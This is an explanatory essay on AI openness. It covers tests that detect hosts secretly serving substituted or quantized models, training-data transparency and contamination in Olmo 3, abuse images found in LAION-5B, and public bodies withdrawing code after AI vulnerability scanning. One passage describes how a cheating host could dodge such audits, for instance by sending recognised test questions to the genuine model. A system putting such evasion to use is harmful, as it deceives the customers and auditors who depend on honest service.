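Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell a full-precision model's texts from those of its quantized copy, using 10,000 training examples of each. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier was right about 98% of the time for entirely different models, and about 80% for larger and smaller models of one family. A host is therefore more likely to get away with serving a quantized copy than with a cruder substitution, which is fairly easy to recognise from the text.

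A statistical test can compare many answers at once. The auditor collects answers to the same questions from the host and from a trusted copy of the model, and measures how different the two collections are. She then mixes all the answers, divides them at random into two new collections, and measures the difference again, repeating this a thousand times. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, she reports a substitution. An honest host has a 5% chance of failing this test.

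In Cai and colleagues' experiments with smaller models, the test detected quantized copies less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%, which is also how often it wrongly flags honest hosts. Even a 20% detection rate would be of little use, because if 10 hosts in 100 were cheating, the test would on average detect two of them and wrongly flag four or five of the other 90. Asking more questions would make the test more accurate but cost more. The test worked better on larger models until the host mixed in answers from the real model. A host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

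*Log probabilities*, which record the probability the model assigned to each word or fragment it produced, are better evidence because they reveal differences that don't show in the text. But four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed did not provide them in March 2025, and a host that recognised a test could respond with the published model's log probabilities.

Researchers have since designed more sensitive tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer from the host among answers from a trusted copy. If the host runs the same model as the copy, its answers should be spread evenly over the ranks, so a cluster near one end suggests that the host has substituted a different model.

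Honest hosts differ too, for instance in their default system prompt or their *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this problem by measuring how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, in standard deviations above what is typical. A different temperature shifts every answer's score slightly, whereas a substitute model produces a few answers that are far from typical.

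Suppose a host sends 20 of 200 requests to a cheaper model whose answers are on average 3.5 standard deviations more surprising. The average over all 200 rises by only 0.35 standard deviations, and an honest host with a slightly higher temperature might produce the same rise. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the cheating host should produce about 14 answers more than three standard deviations above typical, and the honest host about one. According to *API-TAIL*, tests that looked for other signs and had to tolerate the same honest variation had no power to detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

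All these comparisons require a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders can have only if the developer has released the weights. An open-weight release therefore lets customers check other companies' services as well as the model itself. For Grok or GPT-5, outsiders can only ask the same questions month after month and look for changes. They may find that something has changed, but not whether it was the weights, the prompt or a filter.

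Even this testing may break a contract, because six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study prohibited benchmarking or had broader clauses against competing use that could cover it. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight, possibly on condition that the tester notifies the company. The tester would have to do so after the test, because a host that expected a test could run the genuine model until it was over.

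## Language models released with and without their training data

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can test what the model does, but often can't find out why. Suppose a bank runs an open-weight language model on its own computers, and the model writes a refusal letter that directs an applicant to appeal to an office that closed in 2019. The bank's programmers can repeat the request, confirm the mistake and fine-tune the model until it stops making it. But without the training data, which most developers of open-weight models don't release, they can't find out whether the model learned about the office from an old government page, how many other outdated pages it was trained on, or whether the developer's filters removed the newer ones.

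### Three releases compared

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, in January 2025. The company has published stronger models since, but R1 is useful for comparison because two separate projects have graded its openness. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 and improved versions a month later. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes the family as fully open, meaning that its training data, code and weights are public, and puts Stanford's Marin and Switzerland's Apertus in the same category. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights.

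| Item | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 | Apertus | A question that needs this item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | What happens inside the model when it refuses a request? |
| Training code | Some components | Yes | Yes | Which steps turned the data into the weights? |
| Intermediate versions | Only the base model it started from | Yes | Yes | When in training did a habit appear? |
| Training data | No | Yes | Yes, as public collections with scripts to rebuild the mixture | Did the model see this sentence or test question? |
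| Data-preparation code | No | Yes | Yes | By what rule did the developer throw documents out? |
| Test code | No, only scores | Yes | Yes | What exactly counted as a correct answer? |
| Licence | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | May an outsider publish a repaired version? |

The bank could legally do almost the same things with all three models, since both licences are open-source, but the releases differ in what the bank could learn from them. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the hyperparameters for each stage of training, the kind of detail missing from Google's breast-screening paper.

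Some open-weight releases also restrict use. Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that Meta can revoke the Llama licence and could stop releasing models or tighten its terms at any time.

Intermediate versions, usually called checkpoints, are copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. If one checkpoint gives the closed office's address and the one before it doesn't, a researcher can look at the data the model was trained on between the two. Ai2's newest full release, presented in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026, includes 1,707 checkpoints for five small models.

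Models released with their training data are usually weaker than those released without it. Ai2 reports that its 32-billion-weight reasoning model narrowed but did not close the gap with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 of the same size, though it trained on only about a sixth as much text. The leading open-weight models are many times larger than either.

### Tracing an answer to the training text

Ai2 has built a tool called OLMoTrace that could help with a problem like the bank's wrong address. It runs on Ai2's public chat website and, according to *OLMoTrace* (2025), searches the text from every stage of a model's training. It works in four steps:

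1. It finds every stretch of the model's answer that also occurs word for word in the training data, and extends each stretch as far as the match continues.
2. It drops the commonplace ones. For each stretch, it multiplies together the frequencies of the individual words in the training data, and it keeps the stretches with the smallest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten training documents that contain each remaining stretch.
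4. It ranks the documents by how closely they match the question and answer as a whole, and shows them beside the highlighted text.

Multiplying the word frequencies favours long stretches and rare words. Four words that each make up 1% of the training text have a product of 0.01^4 = 10^−8, while four that each make up a millionth of it have a product of 10^−24. In the bank's letter, OLMoTrace would skip "you may write to the", highlight the name and street of the closed office, and show the pages that mention them.

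Ai2 can search trillions of words in seconds because it has prepared an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Each comparison halves the part left to search, so finding a phrase among 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 42 comparisons.

A match shows that the model could have learned a phrase from a document, but not that it did. The model might have learned the address from a paraphrase, which OLMoTrace can't find because it looks only for identical wording. The method works on any model, but it requires all the training data, so only DeepSeek could run such a tool on R1.

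It is slightly unclear how much of the tool's code is public. Its developers published what they call the core part under an open-source licence, but *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) says the code is not public and that its researchers had to rebuild the tool from the paper describing it. Both statements may be true if the published part covers the search but not the ranking. The rebuilt version found the source of all 192 passages that the researchers copied from training data, so the published description was good enough to work from.

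### Memorised text and leaked test questions

Language models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, which matters if the text is private or under copyright. Researchers usually measure this by giving the model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues with the exact next words. But some passages are so predictable that a model could complete them without having seen them.

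*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) separates memorisation from ordinary prediction in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The 32-billion-weight version reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages in its training data, compared with 1.84% for text that was not in the data. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation (1.84/7.54 ≈ 24%) could therefore be explained by the model's ability to predict unfamiliar text. The researchers needed a public list of the training data to know which text the model had been trained on.

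When a model's weights are released without its training data, researchers have to guess what it was trained on. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a way to stop models from reciting memorised text. For an OLMo model, whose training data is public, the researchers searched ten million training sentences and confirmed 634 cases of memorisation. For Meta's Llama 2, they had to substitute a public collection of similar text. They could show that the model stopped reciting passages from this collection, but not that it had ever trained on them.

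Outsiders who have the data and the training code can also change the data and train again. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes how researchers found that a checkpoint of a small OLMo model could recite many documents, especially software licences. They then removed 1,000 memorised sequences from the data and trained a new model to see whether it would still complete them.

Apertus's developers tried to prevent memorisation during training by leaving some tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, so that the model was never trained to predict a whole passage. *Apertus* (2025) reports that neither version reproduced test passages it had been trained on up to 128 times. The models' continuations overlapped with the originals no more than they did for books outside the training data. The developers ran this test themselves, but outsiders have what they need to repeat it.

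Public training data can be too large for outsiders to search without an index. *RECAP* (2025), which tests whether models can reproduce copyrighted books, used OLMo 2 because its data was public. The researchers then found that they lacked the computing power to check each passage against more than 12 terabytes of text. They had to infer from the model's behaviour which bestsellers it had probably been trained on, much as they would have with a closed model.

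Publishing training data can also embarrass the developer. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of logic puzzles in which a model works out, for example, who lives in which house and owns which pet. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the data for the last stage of training Olmo 3's chat version contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles. For puzzles on four-by-four or larger grids, the share was at least 70%.

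The model's score on ZebraLogic rose from 18% to 28.4% in a stage whose data contained no copies of the test puzzles, and then to 32.9% in the stage that had them. The study attributes the last 4.5 points mainly to training on the test. That is likely but not certain, because the earlier gain of 10.4 points shows that further training can also improve the model's reasoning. Comparing the model's scores on the copied puzzles and the others at each stage would help test this explanation, if the comparison allowed for the copied puzzles being larger on average. Anyone can do this, because Ai2 has released the puzzles, the data and the model from each stage.

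Ai2 also says independent researchers have used its open materials to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. Other developers may have made the same mistake as Ai2 with their test questions, or a worse one. This matters when comparing Olmo 3's score with R1's, because only Ai2 has let outsiders look for copies of test questions in its training data.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

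The most serious fault outsiders have found in open training data concerned images. In March 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Tan and colleagues, one of whom works at LAION, credit its datasets with making it possible to build competitive image models in the open.

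In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Without looking at the pictures, his team sent links to those LAION had scored as most likely to be explicit to PhotoDNA, which compares a picture's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. They then searched for pictures similar to the matches. Many links were already dead, so the true number was probably higher.

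The 3,226 cases amount to about one in 1.8 million entries. A random sample of a million entries would contain 0.55 of them on average, so checking one would more likely than not have turned up none. To find the cases, the team needed the complete list and a good idea of where to look.

LAION withdrew the dataset the same month. On 30 August 2024 it released a repaired version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada. LAION also removed links to family photographs that Human Rights Watch had found that year. Some showed Brazilian and Australian children whose names or schools could be identified.

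The list had been public for almost 21 months before its withdrawal. Anyone who downloaded the pictures it linked to was likely to possess illegal images without knowing it, and each new copy of those images harmed the children in them again. Developers had also trained models on the data, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people have used to generate abuse images. Nobody can say how much a few thousand pictures among billions contributed to that ability. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless developers had added safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other copies kept circulating.

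There had also been a warning in 2021, when Abeba Birhane and two colleagues found pornography and racist material in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor, simply by searching it. LAION then published a dataset more than ten times as large. It attached scores for explicit content, which later helped Thiel, but did not first compare the links with lists of known abuse images. If LAION had kept the list of links private, there would have been one less way to spread the children's pictures, but any model trained on it would have learned from the same images without outsiders finding out.

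### Whether a description of the data is enough

The Open Source Initiative accepts a description in place of some training data for reasons besides the privacy of medical records. Some laws allow a developer to train on copyrighted works but not to pass them on, and the rules differ between countries. Indigenous communities may have their own rules about who can share their knowledge. If the definition required developers to release all the data, there could be hardly any open-source AI in fields such as medicine.

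The copyright problem affects even the most open developers. According to *RECAP*, Ai2 told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that much or most of its training data consisted of copyrighted works. Publishing such data helps rights holders find their works in it, and copyright lawsuits can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic settled one over books for $1.5 billion. Apertus's developers reduced the risk by leaving out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including pages collected before the owners opted out.

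Critics answer that the data is the real source of a model. Programmers change an ordinary program by editing its source code, but many faults in a language model originate in the data and can only be properly fixed there. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, argued in October 2024 that the definition erodes the meaning of "open source". The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' right to change their software, also wants the training data released. It accepts that there can be good moral reasons to withhold medical records, and that using a model trained on them might be excusable, but it would still call the model non-free.

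Smith and colleagues describe the disagreement as unresolved. The critics have the better case when it comes to finding faults. A description of Olmo 3's data as "logic puzzles" would not have revealed that the puzzles came from a test. LAION described its selection method openly, but no one could have learned about the abuse images from that description. With a sufficiently detailed description and the filtering code, outsiders could in principle collect the public part of a dataset again, but this would be very expensive, and some of the pages would have disappeared by then.

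The Open Source Initiative is right, however, that a rule can't make medical records publishable. A hospital's model with public weights, public code and a careful description is much easier to test than a closed one, and independent investigators could examine the records under supervision. Whether someone has examined them matters more to a patient than whether the hospital may call the model open-source.

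Mozilla's framework treats openness as a matter of degree and considers each component of a release separately, including data, code, weights and documentation. It deliberately sets no correct level of openness, which avoids the question of which releases should be labelled open. This describes a release more accurately than a single label would, but developers can't fail it, and it doesn't give buyers a quick, simple answer.

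### The Model Openness Framework's classes

The Model Openness Framework is meant to give a simple account of how open a release is, with more detail than a yes or no. It sorts releases into three classes, and each class includes everything in the one below it. LF AI & Data, the part of the Linux Foundation that promotes the framework, also offers an online tool for applying it.

| Class | What the developer must add under open licences |
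|---|---|
| I. Open Science | Training data, data-preparation code, intermediate versions and a research paper |
| II. Open Tooling | Code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data |
| III. Open Model | Final weights and architecture, a technical report, test results, and short documents describing the model and its data |

DeepSeek-R1 is in Class III, according to Smith and colleagues. Olmo 3 and Apertus appear to meet all the requirements of Class I. Only Class I requires the release of complete datasets, although LF AI & Data writes that the framework mandates it. A developer can earn a Class III badge with a short description of the data.

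A model's class indicates what an outsider can check. With a Class III model, the bank can test how the weights behave. With Class II, it can also repeat the developer's tests and train a similar model on other data. It can look for the source of the wrong address only with Class I. But developers use the tool to assess their own releases, so a buyer still has to confirm that the files exist and are complete.

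### How few developers publish their data

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data information that the Open Source AI Definition requires. In the introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss national model released with its weights, data and training code, so the finding evidently applies to the best-known releases and not to all of them. The definition requires only a description of the data, which even developers who would never publish the data itself could have supplied.

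An open-source licence is much more common. The Open Source Initiative says that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence it has approved, but that this does not mean they meet its AI definition. The *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from the British industry body OpenUK, concludes that the definition "did not gain support" and that people increasingly speak of "open weight" models instead. The new term is an improvement because it describes only what most developers release.

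The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics such as the source of the training data, the computing power used and how the company tested the model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect stricter indicators and new companies, but Meta's score dropped by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

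Companies that publish a model's weights do not reliably publish anything else about it. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five companies with open-weight flagship models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, but mainly because of IBM, with 95 points, and AI21 Labs, with 66. The three most influential open-weight developers, DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26) and Meta, averaged 30, slightly below the average of about 35 that the published figures imply for the eight companies with closed models.

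None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Outsiders found such overlap in Olmo 3, and the index suggests that they would have trouble checking for it in almost any other model. The index scores what companies disclose, not whether the disclosures are true or the models are good. It covers only companies, so it does not include Ai2 or the Swiss universities.

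### The European exemption

Releasing a model as open-source can also reduce a company's legal duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must normally write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright compliance policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53 waives the first two requirements if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use. Developers of such a model who are based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.

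The copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory. The waiver also does not apply to models with *systemic risk*, a category that the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate multiplies six calculations by the number of weights in use for each token and by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, uses 37 billion weights at a time and read 14.8 trillion tokens:

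6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

This is about a third of the threshold, so a fairly powerful model can qualify for the waiver. Regulators can still classify a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

The Act's separate exemption for complete AI systems does not cover high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. The hypothetical bank therefore could not avoid its duties by publishing the code of its loan model.

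Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse warned in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024) that the EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models would encourage open-washing. The European Commission closed one loophole in its guidelines of July 2025, which deny the exemptions to models whose licences forbid commercial use or require permission above a certain number of users, as Llama's does above 700 million. This gives developers a good reason to choose a genuine open-source licence.

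The Act gives companies no similar reason to publish their training data. A company that releases weights under the MIT licence gets the same waiver as one that also releases every document it trained on, and the second company faces a greater risk of copyright claims. If legislators want outsiders to be able to find faults like those in LAION-5B, they could make part of the waiver depend on publishing the data or giving supervised access to it.

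### Permission without the means

An open release can still be useless to the people it was meant for. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, distinguish three things that people mean by openness: the *properties* of a release, such as its licence and files; the *actions* it makes possible, such as modifying the model; and the desired *effects*, such as independence from the developer. Each of these doesn't guarantee the next. For example, a licence may permit users to fine-tune a model when they lack the computing power to do it.

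Their main example is an invented organisation that builds a language model for a minority dialect and releases the weights, code, data and documentation under open licences. It hopes that local teachers and programmers will adapt the model. But people in the community may not know that "open source" means they can change it, or may lack access to suitable computers. The documentation and discussions may never appear in their dialect. If someone else owns the training data, the community can't have its own texts removed. Even if local institutions adapt the model at first, they may lack the money to maintain it and come to depend on the organisation again.

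Paris and Rismani borrow this approach from system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in interactions between people, machines and institutions as well as in broken parts. They suggest that developers ask before releasing a model who will use it and what they will need. Their scenario is fictional and they offer no measurements, but a survey in Mozilla's report supports the general point. Developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Of 1,411 respondents, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing power as a challenge, more than named any other.

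Retraining a model is harder still. The Olmo 3 technical report gives a training speed of 1,960 tokens per second on each processor for the 32-billion-weight model. At that speed, a thousand processors would need about five weeks to process six trillion tokens, roughly the amount Ai2 used. Most universities can't repeat that, however complete the release is. Ai2 made the Olmicro models small partly for this reason. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight processors, so a student could test whether removing some documents from the training data removes a fault in the model. The result might not hold for a much larger model.

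Tan and colleagues conclude that governments should pay for computers and institutions that let more people use and improve open models. Funding would help with the cost, but few models hold people's attention for long. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads. Users soon leave each new model for the next one, and most maintenance aims to improve performance, not to fix bugs. Someone who traces a fault in last year's model to its training data may therefore find that the developer has moved on to a newer model, while organisations like the bank are still using the old weights.

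## NHS England and Cal.com withdraw their source code

Owners can also withdraw code they have published. In the spring of 2026, Cal.com, which sells software for booking appointments, and NHS England, which runs England's public health service, did so within about a month of each other, after years of working in the open. Both said AI systems had become too good at finding *vulnerabilities*, faults that an attacker can use to break into a system or steal its data. If publication works because many people can look for faults, it may backfire when some of them are criminals with software that can search without stopping.

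### What each organisation closed

Cal.com had been open-source for five years when it moved its main product to a proprietary licence in April. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, its chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, compared publishing the code to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". The company left a reduced edition for hobbyists, Cal.diy, under the open-source MIT licence. By then its production code differed a good deal from the public version, and programmers had rewritten the parts that handle logins and customers' data. Reviewing Cal.diy therefore reveals little about the code that protects Cal.com's customers, but attackers can still see any fault that the two editions share. Pumfleet hoped to return to open source one day but set no date or condition.

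NHS England's decision covered far more software. Staff guidance quoted in Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* required all source code repositories to be private by default from 11 May. A team that wanted to keep one public had to declare this by 6 May, show an "explicit and exceptional need" and get approval from the Engineering Board. The guidance cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of the AI progress that worried the organisation. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary and applied to "some" source code.

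NHS England may have been losing interest in open code before Mythos became public. In December 2025 it took down its open-source policy pages. In Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (2025), a spokesperson called this a regular clean-up, but a source working with NHS England attributed it to security concerns and a belief that the organisation lacked the capacity to maintain open code.

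Outsiders have had to count the closures themselves. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026), a brief from the Open Source Security Foundation, gives mid-May estimates ranging from nearly 200 repositories to more than 850. For scale, a third-party directory page, *NHS England*, lists 1,287 repositories, of which 371 are active. On 23 November, Näder (2026) reported in *Public code does not stay public by itself* that at least 152 more repositories had disappeared since the start of September, and that about a third had gone since May. The missing repositories include code for vaccinations, screening and primary care, and the programs that produce some health statistics. Näder found no sign that the "temporary" policy was ending. He works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for public bodies to publish their software. The figure of 152 counts repositories missing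 from their old public addresses, so it may include a few that NHS England moved or deleted for unrelated reasons.

It is still unclear what prompted the decision. Kimmich and John write that it followed vulnerabilities reported to NHS England through an Anthropic project. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at the NHS's digital unit NHSX, had offered this explanation only as a guess and asked for the internal documents under freedom-of-information law.

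### What Claude Mythos Preview found

That project, called Glasswing, began in April 2026. Anthropic had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was much better than earlier ones at finding vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. It gave access to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, but did not release the model publicly. After a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

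Anthropic also used the model to search more than a thousand open-source projects for faults. By 22 May the model had flagged 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had examined 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

Far fewer have been repaired. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a mailing list for security specialists in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so they can be compared with the current count.

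| Open-source projects, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received a report | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports and completed about three repairs a day. In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that many reports were too recent to judge, since the usual deadline for a repair is 90 days. The early reports are now past that deadline. Even if all 629 repairs were for the 1,596 faults reported by 22 May, 967 of those faults had no known repair more than five months later.

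Some of the 967 are probably not real faults, because Anthropic had sent most of the early reports without an outside check, at the maintainers' request. Maintainers also repair some faults without announcing it. Anthropic's two-week average for repairing a serious fault presumably covers only the faults repaired by then, so it leaves out the slow cases.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected to having to take the company's word for it. Anthropic does have a good reason to withhold the details of an unrepaired fault, since publishing them would help attackers. It publishes a hash that commits it to the details of each finding, but until those details are released, the hash can't show that the fault is real. Mozilla's repairs are stronger evidence because Mozilla had to make them itself.

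Publication is supposed to improve software through five steps. AI has made one of them, getting a competent reader to look at the code, much easier. Repair is now the slowest step. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer.

### What an attacker gains from the source

The case for closing code depends on three claims: attackers gain more from reading the code than defenders do, closing it takes away the attackers' gain, and losing outside reviewers does less harm than closing the code prevents.

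Publishing source code gives attackers access to it, but the owner could already read it and gains only whatever help outsiders choose to offer. The owner also has to deal with every usable fault, because an attacker needs only one. A small calculation shows how much these asymmetries might matter.

Suppose a booking service has 20 vulnerabilities. An attacker's AI tool finds each one with probability 0.6 if it can read the source and 0.2 if it can only probe the running service. The owner can run a similar tool on its own source as often as it likes. After five independent scans, the probability that the owner has missed a given vulnerability is 0.4^5, or about 1%. The table shows the chance that the attacker finds at least one remaining vulnerability.

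| What the owner does | Source public | Source closed |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs nothing | Almost 100% | 99% |
| Repairs ten of the 20 | Almost 100% | 89% |
| Scans five times and repairs everything it finds | 12% | 4% |

With these invented numbers, closing the code does very little for an owner who leaves the faults in place and helps a careful owner somewhat. But the result depends heavily on how well the attacker can do without the source. If the probability were 0.02 instead of 0.2, closing the code would cut the first row from almost 100% to 33% without any repairs.

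The British government's technology specialists think attackers usually gain only a small advantage from having the source code. On 14 May, three days after NHS England's deadline, the Government Digital Service and the science ministry published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* (2026). It accepts that source code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty" and speed up analysis, and that AI may increase this effect. But it attributes most of the risk to the weaknesses themselves and to slow repair, because attackers can also probe running services and study compiled programs. The guidance gives no measurements to support "modestly". According to Kimmich and John, NHS England has not published an analysis of the threat either, so the size of the attackers' advantage, the most important number in the calculation, remains unknown.

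FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* describes a model that was given only the machine code of an Apple IIe program from 1986, reconstructed the program's logic and found a subtle bug. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy for an app that people install on their phones, but a weaker one against Cal.com's decision, because its customers mostly use a service on the company's computers and never receive the program that runs there. An attacker would have to send requests to the service and study the replies, which takes longer and gives the owner a chance to notice.

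Pumfleet also complained that each commercial scanner he knew of reported different vulnerabilities, so he could never tell whether the code was secure. The five scans in the calculation have the same problem, because a tool that misses a fault once will probably miss it again, while an attacker with a different tool may find it. As with Heartbleed, the practical answer is to use several tools that work in different ways, though no number of clean scans proves that the code is secure.

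In May 2026 Pumfleet debated Avery Pennarun, who runs the network-security company Tailscale and blogs as apenwarr. In the transcript, apenwarr's *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026), Pumfleet added that he couldn't use the best tool, Mythos, and that without it he had no good way to defend against something that might be able to break his code. Pennarun regarded the restricted release as a gift because it gave the makers of critical software time to fix their faults before criminals had a similar model. He expected constant automated review to eventually make software harder to attack, since most of it had never had a security review.

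Both had a point. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations, which still left out most small companies. But those companies could use public models, which Anthropic said could already find many vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones.

### Copies of the withdrawn code

The "source closed" column applies only if the attacker has no copy of the code, which is doubtful for anything that was public for years. Eden (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, reports that a friend had already archived all of the NHS's repositories, which the licences allow anyone to republish. A volunteer called Jonty also keeps a list and copies of code that British public bodies have withdrawn. List (2026), in *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)*, looked through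 this collection and found mostly website components, data analysis and odd bits of server code, "flotsam and jetsam" with no state secrets.

Closing source code gives the least protection to neglected software, which needs it most. An old public copy becomes less useful to an attacker as the owner changes the real program. Cal.com had already rewritten its most sensitive parts, so closing the source probably hides some of its current code. NHS code that a team keeps developing will also diverge from the archived version. But if nobody is working on a program, the archived copy stays accurate, faults included, for as long as the service runs.

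Most of the NHS repositories may never have needed protection. According to Eden, they consisted largely of data, internal tools, guidance and page designs that could not realistically lead to a security incident. He also points out that the NHS published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app while millions of people had it on their phones, without causing any security incidents. This shows that a sensitive public service can operate with its code public, but one success doesn't settle whether publishing is safe, particularly since the app came out before models like Mythos.

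### The value of outside review

NHS England could argue that it gave up little outside review by withdrawing its code. The directory's 371 active repositories have 2,174 stars, or about six each. GitHub users leave stars as bookmarks on projects they like. Stars are a poor measure of how many people read code, but they suggest that most of these repositories didn't have many reviewers. The history of OpenSSL shows that even a famous project may have few.

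Outsiders can also find faults that don't affect security. For example, a program that selects people for a vaccination might leave out everyone whose birthday falls on the cut-off date. An attacker couldn't exploit this mistake and a vulnerability scanner wouldn't report it, but a doctor or statistician who read the code might notice it. The same goes for a wrong formula in a program that produces health statistics. By closing such code for security reasons, NHS England also removes a check on whether it treats patients correctly, and readers of the statistics can no longer see how it calculated them.

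Other public bodies also lose the chance to reuse the code. The guidance warns that closing code can become a "one-way door", because private code diverges from other teams' versions and takes more and more work to prepare for publication again.

Its rule is nearly the opposite of NHS England's. Code stays open unless its owner can write a short *threat model* describing who the attacker is, how publication would help them and how harm could realistically follow. Exceptions should be narrow, time-limited and subject to renewal. Departments were never asked to publish everything, and they should keep passwords, keys, internal addresses and the thresholds of security controls out of public repositories, much as X has good reason to keep its spam detectors private.

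Some departments still follow this approach. In September 2026 the housing ministry open-sourced the system it uses to manage data on the Homes for Ukraine scheme, which places refugees with British hosts. Stevens (2026), in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source*, admits that working in public can be "daunting" because everyone can see the mistakes, and that some code may need to stay private for security. The system holds information about vulnerable people, but the published code does not include their records.

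The guidance is not binding, and NHS England has continued to close repositories. Kimmich and John conclude that open-source policies need an authority willing to enforce them. Eden suggests giving the Government Digital Service a veto over such decisions.

### More reports than a team can repair

A team of three people who maintain a hospital booking system may have a better argument for withdrawing their code than the one NHS England's managers made for them. They could run a scanner on their own code and have 200 credible findings by the next morning. If each finding takes a day to check and repair, one person would need most of a year. During that time, anyone with a similar scanner could produce the same list from the public repository and look for the easiest way in. Telling the team to scan its own code does not answer this argument, because checking and repairing the findings takes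 much longer than the scan.

Maintainers are already in this position. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report faults more slowly so they had time to design fixes. They were also dealing with the kind of AI-written reports that led Daniel Stenberg to end curl's cash rewards. By his count, fewer than 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 described a real vulnerability, compared with more than 15% in earlier years.

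Reports that outside firms have vetted are much better, since the firms confirmed 94% of the findings from Mythos and other Claude models that they had reviewed by November. But a maintainer can close a false report once she has refuted it, while a true one requires her to write a fix, test it and get users to install it. Ending rewards may discourage people from sending in nonsense for money, but it doesn't shorten a long list of real faults.

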